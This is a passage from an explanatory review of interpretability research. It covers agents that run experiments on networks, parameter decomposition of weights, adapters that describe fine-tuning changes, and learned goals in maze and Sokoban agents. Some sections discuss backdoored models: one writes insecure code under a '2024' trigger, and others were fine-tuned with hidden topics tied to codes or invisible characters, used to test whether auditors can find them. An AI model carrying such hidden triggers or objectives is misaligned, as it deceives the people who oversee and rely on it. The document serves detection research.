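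Researchers can also give a verbalizer vectors that don't come from any input. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, fed in the directions of sparse autoencoder features and got passable labels for some of them, though they didn't know why it worked. A neuron's outgoing weights are a vector in the same space, so researchers could try feeding those in too. But the verbalizer was trained on whole activations, in which many features are present at once, so a fluent sentence about a single neuron's weights could easily be made up.

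## Agents that plan and run interpretability experiments

A natural language autoencoder can output a sentence about a planned rhyme, but researchers have to test whether the plan affects the poem. An interpretability agent is a language model that can run such tests without help. It writes code, runs it on the model being studied and uses the results to decide what to try next.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such agent. The agent forms initial hypotheses about what a component does. Whenever it gets new results, it must propose two to five hypotheses that could explain them, then design experiments to choose between those hypotheses. Some experiments must use patching, which means overwriting a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and checking whether the output changes. The agent ends with a single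 account of the component.

An agent that chooses its own inputs can rule out explanations that a fixed set of examples would leave open. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had agents look for the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept. When the concept was cats, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that activated at 33 on a sentence about cats. Passages about cats alone could not show whether the feature responded to the animal or to the letters "cat". Claude then wrote texts that contained those letters but no animal. The feature activated at 44 on "copycat killer" and 25 on "catalytic converter", so Claude rejected it and chose a better one.

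In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues released FIND, a benchmark in which agents describe black-box functions that the researchers already understand. MAIA, which followed in 2024, examines neurons in image models by generating and editing pictures. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) builds on this work to study features in language models. Neither FIND nor MAIA tested whether an agent could explain how the parts of a circuit work together.

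### Explaining a circuit that someone has already found

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called HyVE, which receives a circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and the task. The circuits come from 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow the structure of short programs for tasks like counting, sorting and matching, so each component's intended role is known. Each circuit has one to ten components, and there are 163 components in total.

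One of the transformers outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE observed that the first MLP's output had a different length for "x" than for other tokens, and guessed that this MLP detects "x". It then planned to swap the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens. If the guess is right, giving "c" the activation from "x" should change the outputs to 1, 1, 2/3, as if the input had been x, x, a. When a test refutes a guess, HyVE makes another, up to three per component.

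Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components assigned the right type | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

There were five types of component, and an agent that always picked the most common type would have been right 44% of the time. Descriptions scored 0 if wrong, 0.5 if partly correct and 1 if correct, so even the best averages are just above the score for a partly correct description.

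The task scores are higher, but an agent can often guess the task from the examples. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same model without a prescribed procedure. Both described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code changed something inside the network on only 15 of them. On 12 it only observed activations, and on the other four it never loaded the network. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation based only on behaviour can be valuable if it predicts what a model will do on new inputs, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

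Khan and colleagues had people check where HyVE went wrong on 17 of the components. The three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, scoring 1.94 out of 2 on average. Their plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. For example, one component computed the length of the sequence, but the agent hypothesized that it transformed each token separately and planned to switch off a few neurons, which couldn't have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but nearly half its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes, so many of its hypotheses remained untested.

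Without the experimental testing step, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10 for Claude and 14 for Gemini, and component descriptions got slightly worse. The agents therefore earned most of their score by looking at the activations and making a good first guess, at least on circuits this small.

Khan and colleagues also tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Some of the components look important because their activity correlates with the right answer, but Llama doesn't need them. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct and 2 partly correct. GPT-5.4 had 6 correct, 3 partly correct and 1 wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, had 7 wrong, mainly because it mistook correlation with the answer for causation. One circuit isn't enough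 to show which model is best, but the results suggest that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

### Finding and refining features

HyVE starts with a known circuit, but in a large model, finding where to look is itself a problem. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent has one agent that searches for features related to a topic and another that improves the descriptions of those features. The second agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it up to four times.

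A revised description came out ahead of the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that repeated testing improves descriptions. However, the original was competing against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, one of the revisions would win 80% of the time. With Claude, the original won for 17% of features and the four revisions for 17%, 22%, 22% and 23%, which in a sample of 60 features is hard to distinguish from equal shares. With GPT-4o mini, the original won far more often than one time in five. (The comparison would be kinder to the agent if many searches stopped before the fourth revision.)

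Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original description was about technology and troubleshooting, and the agent discovered that the text also had to be in informal French for the feature to activate. But revision sometimes made descriptions worse. The agent changed a description about medical research to one about "pharmacology and geometry terms" with Spanish word forms, which ranked below the original.

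In one of the sparsely connected transformers that Gao's team had trained, the searching agent also automatically found neurons that the team had identified by hand.

Tan and colleagues tested the search more directly. Each of ten agents had to choose one feature out of 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, for concepts such as Portuguese, tax filing or clinical symptoms. The agents wrote texts and received the features' activations on those texts. The researchers then compared the agents' choices with reference features experts had selected on Neuronpedia.

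Prominence depends on where a feature comes when all the features are listed by how active they are on texts about the concept. If r is the average position of the agent's feature and r₀ that of the expert's, the score is 100 × 2r₀/(r + r₀). For example, an agent whose feature averages 15th place when the expert's averages 5th gets 50. Selectivity measures how reliably the feature separates those texts from others, including confusing ones such as English texts about Portugal. Steering measures how much more the model writes about the concept, or in the language, when the feature is turned up. These are the averages over 20 tasks:

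| | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The experiment's design partly explains the gap in steering. The interface returned only activations and positions, so the agents couldn't try steering with a feature before choosing it. The experts' features had an advantage because some came from a public list of features that people already used for steering. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature steered slightly better than the experts' feature, scoring 89 against 85.

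Other failures were the agents' own fault, because they designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature even though it activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 measured an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, dismissed it as negligible and submitted the feature as one for clinical symptoms.

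### Whole research projects

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) went further with *Mechanist*, a system whose agents carry out complete projects. Separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. They can draw on a database of 13,000 interpretability studies and a library of 32 methods.

In one project, Mechanist studied how models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model might wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, Mechanist found an attention head that mattered mainly for questions about the belief. Setting its output to zero cut accuracy on those questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts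 stayed at 71%. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%.

Mechanist calls this a theory of belief, but the second result might have a simpler explanation. Without the three heads, the model may repeat whatever answer the prompt mentions, which is right for questions about James and wrong for questions about the facts. The ablations show that the heads have an effect, but not what algorithm they carry out. Turning up the relevant heads improved the models' answers by 15 percentage points in a 410-million-parameter model, 9 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

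Wang and colleagues also gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design experiments to test them. Three human experts graded the work. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code. These are good marks for careful experimental work, but the agents were given the ideas that the papers' researchers had to come up with themselves, and no people did the same exercise for comparison.

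A much larger trial suggests that agents are better at checking results than at interpreting them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, though not only for interpretability. The agents recomputed each other's results from saved files and caught errors by running code. But in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. An agent making this mistake in interpretability could ablate a component, see no change, and conclude that the component does nothing, when another part of the network has compensated for its loss.

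### More searching or better ideas

Agents can improve on human work by running more experiments or by having better ideas about what to test. The benefit of running more experiments is clearest when the work consists of many similar tasks, such as describing single neurons, as Tigges and colleagues' agents did. InterpAgent's revisions may also have helped mainly by providing more descriptions to choose from.

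In Tan and colleagues' experiments, how much an agent searched had little relation to its overall score. Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features per task and Claude Sonnet 5 only 14, yet they scored almost the same. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most texts, 115 different ones per task, and came seventh of ten, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation with overall score was only about 0.16 for the number of features tested and about −0.2 for the number of texts. This doesn't show that extra searching is useless, because an agent may search longer when it is struggling. Overall scores had a much stronger correlation, 0.80, with an independent index of the models' general ability. More capable models therefore seem to be better at interpretability research, which lends some support to the idea that AI could become superhuman at it.

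Most evidence on new ideas comes from machine learning in general. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye tested whether frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never encountered. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This was an early result based on a single technique.

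Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of their agents' studies of continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old abilities) with 166 human papers. About 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This comparison favours people because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies hadn't gone through similar selection. When AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with ordinary human preprints, the human papers led on novelty by only 0.39 points out of 10. Sharing results didn't always help the agents explore. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader.

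AI can have new ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev, 2026) cites two widely discussed mathematical results that swarms of agents produced in 2026. But an interpretability agent has no proof checker to reject its bad ideas, so it has to judge for itself whether an experiment supports its explanation. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 made mistakes in that judgment.

### Whether agents outperform people

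None of these interpretability studies timed people and agents on the same investigation. The closest comparison is in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), where people took 2.11 times as long to reproduce the computational results of published papers without an agent as with one. The true difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without an agent hit a three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything except the initial setup. A laboratory could run many agents at once, but somebody would still have to check their work. Within weeks, Gusev's swarms produced notes, papers and proofs that would take people months to review in full.

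The best result for the quality of agents' work is still from alignment training, where Chen and colleagues reported that agents outperformed experienced researchers. The agents' methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. This is consistent with Owen and Bye's result, because Chen and colleagues' agents only had to beat what a researcher could do in eight hours, while Owen and Bye compared theirs with a finished research project.

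The evidence so far suggests that agents can speed up interpretability research, working at or somewhat below the level of a good researcher. It doesn't show that they can understand networks in ways that people couldn't. Mechanist's belief project comes closest to an original discovery, but it relied on the familiar methods of ranking attention heads by importance and then removing them.

The tests would also have had trouble detecting work better than that of human researchers. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* that agents often fail to make the same key decisions as human researchers, but a different decision isn't necessarily worse. Khan and colleagues graded HyVE against human-written descriptions, so the judges could have marked an agent wrong for noticing something about a circuit that the annotators had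 missed.

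## Taking apart the weights themselves

An agent that runs experiments on a network learns only about the inputs it tries. In the model with the 2024 trigger, a method that works directly on the weights might find those responsible for the insecure code before anyone types the trigger. It might also explain how the model computes its activations. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the company's research on weights, points out that reading the activations doesn't immediately explain how they are computed.

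Researchers have tried to interpret weights by splitting weight matrices into simple pieces (parameter decomposition) and by training language models to describe what a change to their own weights has done.

### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 1), and (0, 1) into (1, −1). We can split W by column into two pieces that add up to W. Piece A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and piece B has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). B outputs (0, 0) on the input (1, 0), so removing B doesn't change the result for that input.

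Both pieces have rank one, so each is the product of two vectors, uvᵀ. Given an input x, such a piece outputs (v · x)u, which is u scaled by how much of x lies along v. For piece A, v is (1, 0) and u is (1, 1).

W also splits by row into piece C, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and piece D, with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). These pieces also have rank one and add up to W.

| Input | Output of W | Needed if split by column | Needed if split by row |
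|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | A | C and D |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | B | C and D |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | A and B | C |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | A and B | D |

The column split gives the simpler account of what happens on each input if the network's inputs are usually (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the row split does if they are usually (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights are the same in both cases, so they can't determine on their own which split is simpler. Parameter decomposition therefore has to run the network on a lot of text, even though it takes apart the weights.

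That weakens the hope of finding behaviour that no input has triggered. The weights behind such behaviour must be somewhere in the pieces, because the pieces add up to the whole matrix, but nothing ensures that those weights get a piece of their own. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, met a version of this problem when they decomposed a small language model using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The pieces reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing them badly disrupted the model on other text, because the two prompts had left much of each piece arbitrary. Weights that matter only for a rare trigger can likewise be split arbitrarily among the pieces if the trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition.

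### Testing which pieces the model needs

In every version of parameter decomposition, the pieces must add up to the original weights, the model should need few of them on any one input, and each piece should be simple. The versions differ mainly in how they determine which pieces the model needs for a given input.

The attribution-based version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), estimated how much each component contributed to the output. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them with random ablations. It worked on harder toy networks, and other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a whole language model.

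In the stochastic version, a second neural network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece a causal importance g at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The training procedure then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary piece keeps its full strength, while a removable one gets a random strength between zero and full. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances until the model's output stays nearly the same whatever r is.

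It would be easier to remove all the removable pieces at once, but then errors could cancel out. Suppose the column split had two extra pieces, E with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), and F with rows (−5, 0) and (0, 0). All four pieces still add up to W. On the input (1, 0), removing E and F together leaves the output at (1, 1), so both look unnecessary. But removing only F changes the output to (6, 1). A decomposition could even have a separate made-up piece for every training text, each producing the right output for that text alone. It would pass the easier test perfectly but contain no information about how the network works.

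Random strengths expose many such tricks, but not all. A language model has thousands of removable pieces, and removing a few particular combinations can do enormous damage even if removing the average combination does little. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible. When the researchers trained a decomposition without the adversary, they could find ablations of supposedly removable pieces that made the output worse than random.

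Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_rem.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_adv | Changes in the output under the most damaging ablations the adversary finds |
| L_rand | Changes in the output under random ablations |
| L_imp | High causal importances, so that each token needs few pieces |
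| L_freq | Pieces that a large number of tokens need |
| L_rem | The remainder, or whatever is left of a matrix after subtracting all its pieces |

The first two losses measure the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero when the next-word probabilities haven't changed. L_freq is included because two unrelated jobs can sometimes fit into one rank-one piece. The penalty for a piece needed for s tokens is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). That expression is about 4,484 for one piece needed for 500 tokens, but totals about 3,986 for two pieces needed for 250 tokens each, so L_freq favors separating the jobs. The researchers treat this as a stand-in for simplicity and say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. A more capable interpreter might come up with a better definition of simplicity.

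An adversary can also be too strong. If hundreds of unused pieces each add a little noise, the positive and negative noise normally cancel out. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the pieces with negative noise and ruin the output, even though the model wasn't using any of them. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary apply the same ablations to a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit how the noise happens to fall on a single text. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

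### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding and unembedding tables. They split only the 24 matrices outside those tables. The procedure allowed up to 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, the model needs 205 of those, about 2%, at each token.

The procedure didn't use more pieces when it had room for more. In four runs with between half and four times as much room, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, by a slightly different count. In the same comparison, transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate an MLP with a wider and sparser one, kept producing more units as they got more room. The procedure's stable count suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model, not just on a setting that someone chose.

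The pieces are less stable. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece to its nearest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. Identical pieces would have scored 1, and untrained ones scored 0.01. The reading and writing directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two interpreters could list different pieces for the same network and both be right, which would make it harder to check one against the other.

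All the pieces together, without the remainder, predict text almost as well as the original model, with an average error of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the pieces marked as needed at each token, the error rises to 2.94. The original model reached that level after about 12% of its training, so those pieces alone leave out a good deal of what it learned. The pieces marked as removable aren't always safe to remove. The adversary could push the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and to 40, a complete breakdown, after 320.

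Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, labeled the 10,000 most frequently used pieces. For each piece, it received up to 30 passages showing where the piece was important, along with the words most associated with it, and wrote a label of about eight words. These labels describe when the model uses a piece, so they have much the same weaknesses as labels for neurons. For example, two pieces are active mainly just after the first token of a text, but their labels omit this. In a test where a judge model had to spot the odd passage out of five, the pieces did about as well as the units of ordinary transcoders, provided very low importances were ignored.

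The clearest advance is in attention layers, where one job is often spread over several heads. Once the query and key matrices are in pieces, the score between two positions becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y).

Here x and y are the residual streams at the two positions, and each term pairs one query piece with one key piece. The formula leaves out rescaling and an adjustment for the distance between the positions. The second layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which makes 720 pairs.

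One of these pairs produces much of the layer's attention to the previous few tokens. The model needs both pieces at more than 96% of positions, and both have substantial weights in several heads. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution to the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been high. Someone studying one head at a time would have seen only parts of this mechanism. Another query piece, active on forms of "to be", works with a key piece for "it" to pick out phrases such as "it is".

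### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction. When they removed everything outside the set, six pieces were enough. Four of them carry information from "princess" to the next position, namely that a princess is female. The other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

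The six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. When the adversary could switch the other pieces back on in any combination, the probability dropped below 0.0005. The researchers then repeated the search with the adversary included and got a set of 150 pieces, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the pieces of the full model that favour other words and the pieces that hold those back.

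*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the same problem probably affects much of the published work on finding subnetworks, because most of it removes parts of a model without an adversary. The evidence is a few prompts in one small model, which is more a reason to retest published circuits than to discard them. The six pieces also produced "her" after "The lady lost", so they do show what is sufficient for the prediction, but that doesn't establish how the model arrives at it.

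Nobody has fully explained the 150 pieces. The researchers traced the two strongest pathways by hand, and even there they found that one piece on the "female" pathway is also active in scientific text. Their graph shows how strongly each piece influenced the others on this prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could use it to calculate the model's output, and it isn't a full account of the algorithm. A similar graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the graph for the princess.

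The researchers want to automate this tracing, and agents that already run ablations could do much of it. An interpreter with a large memory would be better at combining many such graphs, since a person who has to study 150 pieces for one word can't get through many sentences.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model, changing what one piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. It mostly did. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects, even though the researchers had picked this task because it looked easy for their method.

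### Larger models

Qwen3-32B has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the 28 million in this decomposition, and Vigouroux and Sharkey say the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle frontier models. The method also needs a second network to predict which pieces are needed. Judging by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. Nobody has interpreted it, although researchers can test its predictions by ablation without understanding how it works.

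Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in the remainder. Unlike in their two-prompt experiment, they also train on general text, which stops the pieces from interfering with other inputs. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, they found 1,638 pieces in the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these pieces still predicted CSS fairly well and failed on other languages.

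They then applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The model normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and they found 248 pieces for these two prompts. When they swapped the writing directions of selected pieces, the completions switched, with very little effect on other text. This is strong evidence that the pieces store those associations, because the training hadn't optimised for swapping. But someone has to choose the inputs first, so the method doesn't help with an unknown trigger.

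Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a different method for handling larger models. They tie each piece to one activation feature, so the piece is used only when that feature is active. They also train the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which gives a more direct signal than the final output of the whole model. They tested both methods on one matrix from each of three models, again by having a judge model pick the odd one out of five examples. The table shows how often the judge succeeded, compared with 20% for guessing.

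| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's pieces were at most barely more coherent than chance. The developers of a competing method ran this test, and Goodfire's team might have tuned its own method better. Cao and colleagues left out the losses that require pieces to add up to the original matrix and to survive arbitrary ablations, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Goodfire's team introduced such requirements to rule out explanations that look convincing but are incomplete, like the one with six pieces. So Cao and colleagues have shown that pieces of a larger model can be readable, but they have provided less evidence about whether those pieces are faithful.

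Researchers can check faithfulness more directly when they know the answer in advance. Vigouroux and Sharkey used a toy network in which earlier work had found 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. When they targeted three of the features, their method recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues recovered parts of a circuit that researchers had already traced. The circuit determines which of two named people a sentence should mention next. Removing one query piece and one key piece largely suppressed a known attention pattern.

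Recovering the whole program behind a network would be a harder test. The small transformers that Khan and colleagues gave to their agents would suit this test because the programs behind the transformers are known. But those agents could run the networks and see example outputs, so their scores don't measure how well an AI could reconstruct a program from weights alone.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

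Interpreting a change to a model's weights is easier than interpreting all of them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had changed them.

They started with a base model M and made thousands of fine-tuned versions M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then trained an adapter A, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of these versions, to minimise the average of

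−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A).

This is low when the fine-tuned model with the adapter gives the right answer a high probability. If the adapter has learned something general, it should also work on fine-tuned models that weren't in its training set.

In the main test, each of 4,760 versions had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, that it brought up only when a message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100 without giving the code. A judge model rated the answers on a five-point scale for how close they were to the true topics.

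| Method | Code as trigger | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |
| Asking the model about its training | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Asking 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |

In both comparison methods, another model, o4-mini, guessed the topic from the answers. The adapter had been trained only on versions with codes, so its success with invisible characters shows that it could recognise more than one kind of trigger. It did about as well as the method of asking 20 questions with the trigger included. In this case, information in the weights revealed behaviour that no test input had triggered.

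In a second test, each version learned about a made-up event from 100 news stories, and the adapter had to supply a headline. The adapter again did better than the alternatives, one of which was to have the model write a story and o4-mini summarise it.

However, an adapter trained for hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines. Each adapter answered a single fixed question and needed thousands of examples with known answers. The topic adapter, which was trained on small, restricted weight changes, still worked well on unrestricted changes to Gemma 3 4B, but less well on those to Qwen3 4B. Goel and colleagues expect more varied training to help, and scores on hidden topics rose steadily with more data. An AI that could build and train on a far wider range of modified models might get much further, although it would have to guess which kinds of hidden behaviour to include.

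The adapter changes the model so that the model's own computation produces a description; it doesn't take the weights as input. The description doesn't show which weights are responsible, and a wrong one can sound just as convincing as a right one. Parameter decomposition could help to check it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes decomposing only the weight changes from fine-tuning. If an adapter's output described a hidden interest in the NBA, a researcher could look for the parts of the weight change responsible, remove them and see whether the behaviour disappeared. But this requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and there may be no such version for an aim that formed gradually during the original training.

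## Finding a learned objective inside a network

Without an earlier version of the model to compare with, an interpreter has to find a learned objective in the finished network. Nobody has settled what an objective inside a network is, and what the interpreter could find depends on the answer.

### What there would be to find

Suppose a trained agent usually walks to the cheese in a maze. Its network could produce this behaviour in several ways.

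An agent that seeks cheese might have an explicit target. Some activations would hold the location of the cheese, and later layers would work out a route to whatever location those activations held. An interpreter could find the activations, change them and predict where the agent would go instead. To identify the objective, the interpreter would also have to examine the later weights, because an agent that avoided cheese would need to store its location too.

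The network might instead contain many habits, such as moving up and to the right or turning towards nearby cheese. An interpreter could list these habits and what triggers each one, but it might find no single objective. To predict the agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar maze, the interpreter would have to work out which habits would have the most influence there.

The network may also have no part that corresponds to the aim. People can predict a river's course by assuming that it heads for the lowest ground, although nothing in the water represents low ground. An interpreter could correctly describe every mechanism in such a network and still have to work out what the agent does across many mazes before naming the aim.

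### Mazes and boxes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a 3.5-million-parameter network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork between the two routes, predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent's aim therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

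About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that line up with the maze. In 11 of them, activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these 11 channels with ones from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

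Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find. They also found circuits for only one of the two goals. An auditor who stopped at the cheese channels would have reported the aim the developers intended and missed the goal of reaching the corner.

More recent work on Sokoban has got further. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in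 which direction. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. The agent itself took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81%. Edits based on untrained probes worked in 4 to 34% of cases.

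Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that probes weren't necessary for a network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labeled 75. In 59 of these, high activations mark squares that a box or the agent will leave in a particular direction. Wiping what those 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

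Taufeeque and colleagues could then interpret some of the weights. Small grids of weights between the channels extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path until the blocked path disappears and another can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, longer paths became stable and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level.

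This is a rare case of people reading part of a planning algorithm from weights and using what they learned to change the network's behaviour. But nobody has found a separate component in the network that represents the goal "get the boxes onto the targets". As far as the published analysis shows, that goal is implicit in the weights that start backward paths at the targets and those that stop paths there. Both teams also knew what to search for, because they knew the rules of the game and what a plan would look like. An interpreter looking for an unknown goal in a language model would have much less information to guide the search.

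### A chess network that overrules its own look-ahead

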